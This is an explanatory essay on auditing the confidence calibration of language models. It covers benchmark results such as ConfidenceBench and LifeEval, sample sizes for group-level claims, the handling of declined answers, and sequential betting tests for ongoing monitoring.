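The researchers rank models by Brier score, which depends both on calibration and on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a better Brier score than Opus 4.1 but a higher expected calibration error (ECE), so its better Brier score is not good evidence of better calibration.

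Chance could explain most of the ECE of the best models. If a perfectly calibrated model has Brier score $v$ on $n$ questions sorted into $B$ bins, its estimated ECE averages at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2Bv}{\pi n}}.$$

With ten bins, 200 questions and a Brier score of 0.103, noise alone would produce an expected calibration error of 0.057. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.069 is not far above that, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.344 is far too large to be noise.

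The published margins of error are too small for a claim about new questions, because they measure only how much results changed between runs on the same 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same accuracy in all three runs, so its reported standard deviation is zero, but a different random sample of 200 questions could easily have changed its accuracy by several points. The benchmark is also only in English and has no user groups.

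*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of English questions. Average confidence was 88%, while average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

One of the six sets, LifeEval, is designed to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability for each guess, so evaluators can compare it with the model's confidence on every question without grading noise, which is rarely possible.

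On the hardest questions, where guesses had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%, so the models were overconfident by 24.6 points. On the easiest, where guesses had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. If 32% of a test's questions were the hardest kind and 68% the easiest, the average gap would be about zero. A different mix could make the same models look overconfident or underconfident overall.

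If a developer's Swahili test questions are harder than its English ones, the model will probably look more overconfident in Swahili, even if it would respond the same way to equally hard questions in both languages. LifeEval can't show whether confidence is reliable for older users or for women, because the ages and sexes in its questions are those of the people described, not the people asking.

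Calibration error is also a standard measure on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines. Matta and colleagues describe the version used, root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than ECE does. Because this error is an average, a good score doesn't guarantee good calibration for any particular language or user group. The results of Michael and colleagues also suggest that models will tend to be more overconfident on a very hard exam than on users' everyday questions.

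### Rewriting "calibrated for all users"

"Calibrated for all users" could mean that the model is calibrated on average over all users' questions. An evaluator can test that, but the model could still be miscalibrated for a particular group. The phrase could also mean that the model is calibrated for each user, but almost no user asks enough questions to test this. With 20 graded answers and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error for one user's calibration gap is about 18 percentage points. If the phrase covers every group anyone might define, no finite sample can confirm it.

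A developer could replace it with something like this:

> We drew a random sample of factual questions that adults asked version 3 of our model in March. Right after each answer, we asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. In each of 12 languages and each of 5 age bands, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the model's average confidence and its accuracy was entirely between −5 and +5 percentage points. Fluent speakers graded the answers as right or wrong without seeing the confidences. We give the number of graded answers in each group and separately list the questions the model declined.

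Each part of this statement prevents a different misunderstanding:

| Part of the claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Confidence signal and wording of the request | The developer tests one signal, and users see another |
| Grading rule | A lenient grader hides overconfidence |
| Population, dates and model version | The result comes from easier questions or an older model |
| Named groups | The developer picks the groups that look best |
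| Error measure | Readers take an average gap of zero to mean calibration at every confidence level |
| Tolerance | Readers can't tell how large an error the developer considers acceptable |
| Answers per group | A small sample finds no significant error, and readers take this as proof of calibration |
| Rule for handling many groups | Some groups pass or fail by chance |

The rewritten claim is weaker than "calibrated for all users", but others can check it. It covers only the average gap in each group, because testing a limit on the gap at every confidence level would take several times as many graded answers.

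### Twelve languages and five age bands

Suppose the developer supports this claim with 6,000 questions, spread evenly over the 12 languages and 5 age bands. The model gets 80% of them right and gives every answer nearly the same confidence. Each question counts toward one language and one age band, so the claim covers 17 overlapping groups. The margins of error for the calibration gap, in percentage points, are:

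| Group | Questions in each | 95% margin | 95% margin corrected for 17 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 500 | ±3.5 | ±5.3 |
| Age band | 1,200 | ±2.3 | ±3.4 |
| One language and one age band | 100 | ±7.8 | not in the claim |

The margin to use depends on what the developer does with the results. If the developer publishes the claim only when all 17 groups pass, the uncorrected margins are enough, because a single badly calibrated group should stop publication. If the developer looks at the results first and then names the languages that passed, the corrected margins are necessary, because with 12 languages there are more chances for a badly calibrated one to pass by luck and be named.

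With the corrected margins, the audit can't certify any language. Even if the measured gap is zero, the interval runs from −5.3 to +5.3 points, which is wider than the tolerance. The age bands can pass, but only if their measured gaps are below about 1.6 points.

Under the uncorrected margins, a language passes if its measured gap is at most 1.5 points in either direction. A language in which the model is perfectly calibrated passes about 60% of the time. If the model is perfectly calibrated in all 12 languages, the chance that they all pass is about one in 500, so the developer would almost certainly fail to support the claim. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,200 questions per language, or 14,300 in all. If the model is actually overconfident by two points in every language, the total rises to about 35,000.

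The same 6,000 questions are more useful for finding large calibration gaps. If confidence in one language averages 0.9 while accuracy is 0.8, a test corrected for 17 groups detects the ten-point gap more than 99% of the time. If confidence averages 0.85 instead, the test detects the five-point gap only 43% of the time. The developer could therefore make the weaker but true claim that the audit would almost certainly have detected a ten-point gap in any of the languages.

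Even a certified claim would not cover combinations of language and age. Suppose the model is overconfident by 20 points for Swahili speakers over 65 and calibrated for everyone else. Suppose also that these users supply a fifth of the Swahili questions and a twelfth of the questions from people over 65. The gap is then −4 points for Swahili and −1.7 for the age band, so the claim is still true. Certifying all 60 combinations to within five points would take about 40,000 questions in total if each perfectly calibrated combination is to have an 80% chance of passing.

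An even spread of questions also differs from real use. In one language, for example, 60% of users might belong to the youngest age band, and 20%, 10%, 7% and 3% to the other four. To estimate the gap for these users, the developer has to weight the five bands by their shares. The estimate then depends mostly on the 100 questions from the youngest band, and its margin grows from 3.5 to 5.1 points, so this language could not pass even without a correction for the number of groups.

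### Evidence for an outside auditor

An auditor needs one row for every question the developer asked, including those the model declined. Each row should contain the question, the answer, the unrounded confidence, the grade, the user's language and age band, and the model version. If the product rounds the confidence before displaying it, the auditor needs the rounded value too. The auditor can then recompute the gaps, try other confidence bins, and find out whether several rows came from the same question or user, none of which is possible with only a table of ECE values by group.

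How a study handles missing answers can change its result. When a model declined a question or gave an unreadable reply, ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose one of the four options at random and assigned it a confidence of 25%. Such an answer is right a quarter of the time, so it is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano had missing answers for 18.7% of its questions, the highest rate in the study, so this applied to nearly a fifth of its results. Many refusals across the study were about copyright, because some models declined to reproduce words from books. The researchers had good reason to use this rule, because leaving out declined questions would have favored models that decline the hard ones.

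The same rule, under which declined questions add zero to the measured gap, could hide a problem when groups are compared. Suppose a model is overconfident by ten points on the questions it answers in both English and Swahili, but declines 5% of the English questions and 30% of the Swahili ones. The measured gap is −9.5 points in English and −7 in Swahili. The model then appears better calibrated in Swahili only because it declines more questions in that language.

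Michael and colleagues instead removed every question that any of their models failed to answer in a usable form. This kept the comparison between models fair, but it cut a set of 230 logic questions to 86. They also left out 54 responses in which a model hedged with phrases such as "maybe", because their preregistered plan had no rule for scoring hedges and they decided against adding one after seeing the data. An auditor can handle both problems by reporting the share of declined questions in each group alongside the calibration gap for the rest.

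Selective reporting is harder to detect. If a developer tries ten ways of asking for confidence, each on its own 500 questions, and the model is overconfident by 6 points with all of them, the smallest measured gap will average about 3.2 points by chance. If the developer publishes only that result, an auditor who recomputes it from the raw data will get the same number. To detect the selection, the auditor would need a list of all the tests the developer ran, or a dated plan written before the first one. Michael and colleagues published their departures from their plan, including a change to how they scored LifeEval. The safest check is to repeat the chosen method on new questions.

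The developer must not see new questions before the test. ConfidenceBench's first author wrote all 200 of its questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data. ConfidenceBench acknowledges that this privacy also limits outside checks of individual questions. An independent auditor could hold such a set and let other experts inspect it confidentially, or publish it after one use and write another. The developer can see any questions sent to its servers, so an auditor who wants to reuse them has to rely on the developer's promise not to train on them.

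The auditor also has to check that the test measures the confidence people see. Most chatbot users never ask for a number. They judge how sure a model is from its hedges and tone, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, and a claim based on stated percentages doesn't cover those signals. The wording of the request can also influence the percentages. In ConfidenceBench, the prompt explained that 25 meant guessing at random among the four options, and models often gave 25 as their confidence on the unknowable questions, although they were right more than 25% of the time. A real user is unlikely to give such an explanation.

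If privacy prevents the developer from sharing users' questions, the auditor could run the analysis on the developer's computers and take away only the results. The auditor should draw the sample from the logs, because nobody outside can confirm that a sample drawn by the developer is random. Fluent speakers should then regrade some of the answers in each group.

### Checking again after each update

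A result for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In ConfidenceBench, Anthropic's Opus 4.1 had an ECE of 0.124, Opus 4.5 had 0.141 and Opus 4.6 had 0.069. With 200 questions, the difference between the first two could be due to chance, but the drop to 0.069 is probably real. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst-calibrated model in the study, although it was one of Google's newest. A model's settings may also matter. GPT-5's ECE was 0.067 with standard reasoning and 0.078 with low reasoning, though this difference could also be due to chance.

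An auditor might therefore want to keep grading answers for as long as the model is in use. But an ordinary test's false-alarm rate is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor applies a 5% test to all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps growing with more batches.

Sequential tests avoid this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and, before seeing each grade, bets on whether the answer will be right, at odds set by the model's confidence. After $n$ answers the auditor's wealth is

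$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(Y_i-C_i)\big),$$

where $Y_i$ is the grade, $C_i$ is the confidence and $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. A negative $\lambda_i$ makes money when the model is overconfident. The auditor may choose each bet in light of all earlier grades, as long as no single loss could make the wealth negative.

If the model is calibrated, the odds are fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever becoming rich by luck:

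$$P\big(W_n\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big)\le\alpha.$$

The auditor raises an alarm when the dollar grows to $20. For a calibrated model, the probability of an alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks or when the audit stops. Kato uses the same kind of bets to monitor contradictions between a model's answers when no grades are available.

Suppose the model always states 0.8 but is right only 75% of the time. An auditor who suspects 75% accuracy sets $\lambda=-0.3125$. Each right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.9375, and each wrong one multiplies it by 1.25, so the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.0074 per answer on average. If the auditor puts half of the dollar on overconfidence and half on underconfidence, the alarm comes after about 500 answers on average. An ordinary test needs about as many answers for 80% power, but here the auditor can check for an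 alarm after every answer. Some audits will take much longer than average, though larger errors usually trigger the alarm sooner.

How soon the alarm sounds depends heavily on the size of the bet. If the auditor bets as though accuracy were 70% when it is 75%, the wealth grows so slowly that the alarm takes about 3,000 answers on average. Auditors can divide the dollar among several bet sizes, or adjust the bet as grades come in. If they divide it among four sizes and one is right, the alarm comes about 190 answers later than if they had bet the whole dollar at that size.

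To monitor the 17 groups of the earlier example, the auditor can run a separate series of bets for each group and raise an alarm in any group where the wealth reaches 340, which is 17 times 20. The chance of any false alarm then stays below 5%, even though the groups overlap. Detecting a five-point gap in one language takes an average of about 880 answers in that language, or nearly three months at ten graded answers a day.

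The guarantee requires each confidence to be calibrated given everything the auditor has already seen. Grading several answers to the same question breaks this condition and could let the auditor make money betting against a model that is calibrated on average, so the auditor should grade only one answer per question.

A long period of good calibration can delay the discovery of a later problem. While the model is calibrated, an auditor who places a fixed bet on overconfidence loses a little on most answers, and after 1,000 answers the auditor's money has typically shrunk to about a thousandth of its starting value. If an update then makes the model overconfident by five points, the alarm takes about 1,450 further answers instead of 500. It is better to restart the test with a new dollar for each version. To keep the total false-alarm rate below 5%, the auditor can allow 2.5% for the first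 version, 1.25% for the second, and so on. Each halving adds about 94 answers to the average delay. This works only if the developer announces its updates, so that the auditor knows when to restart.
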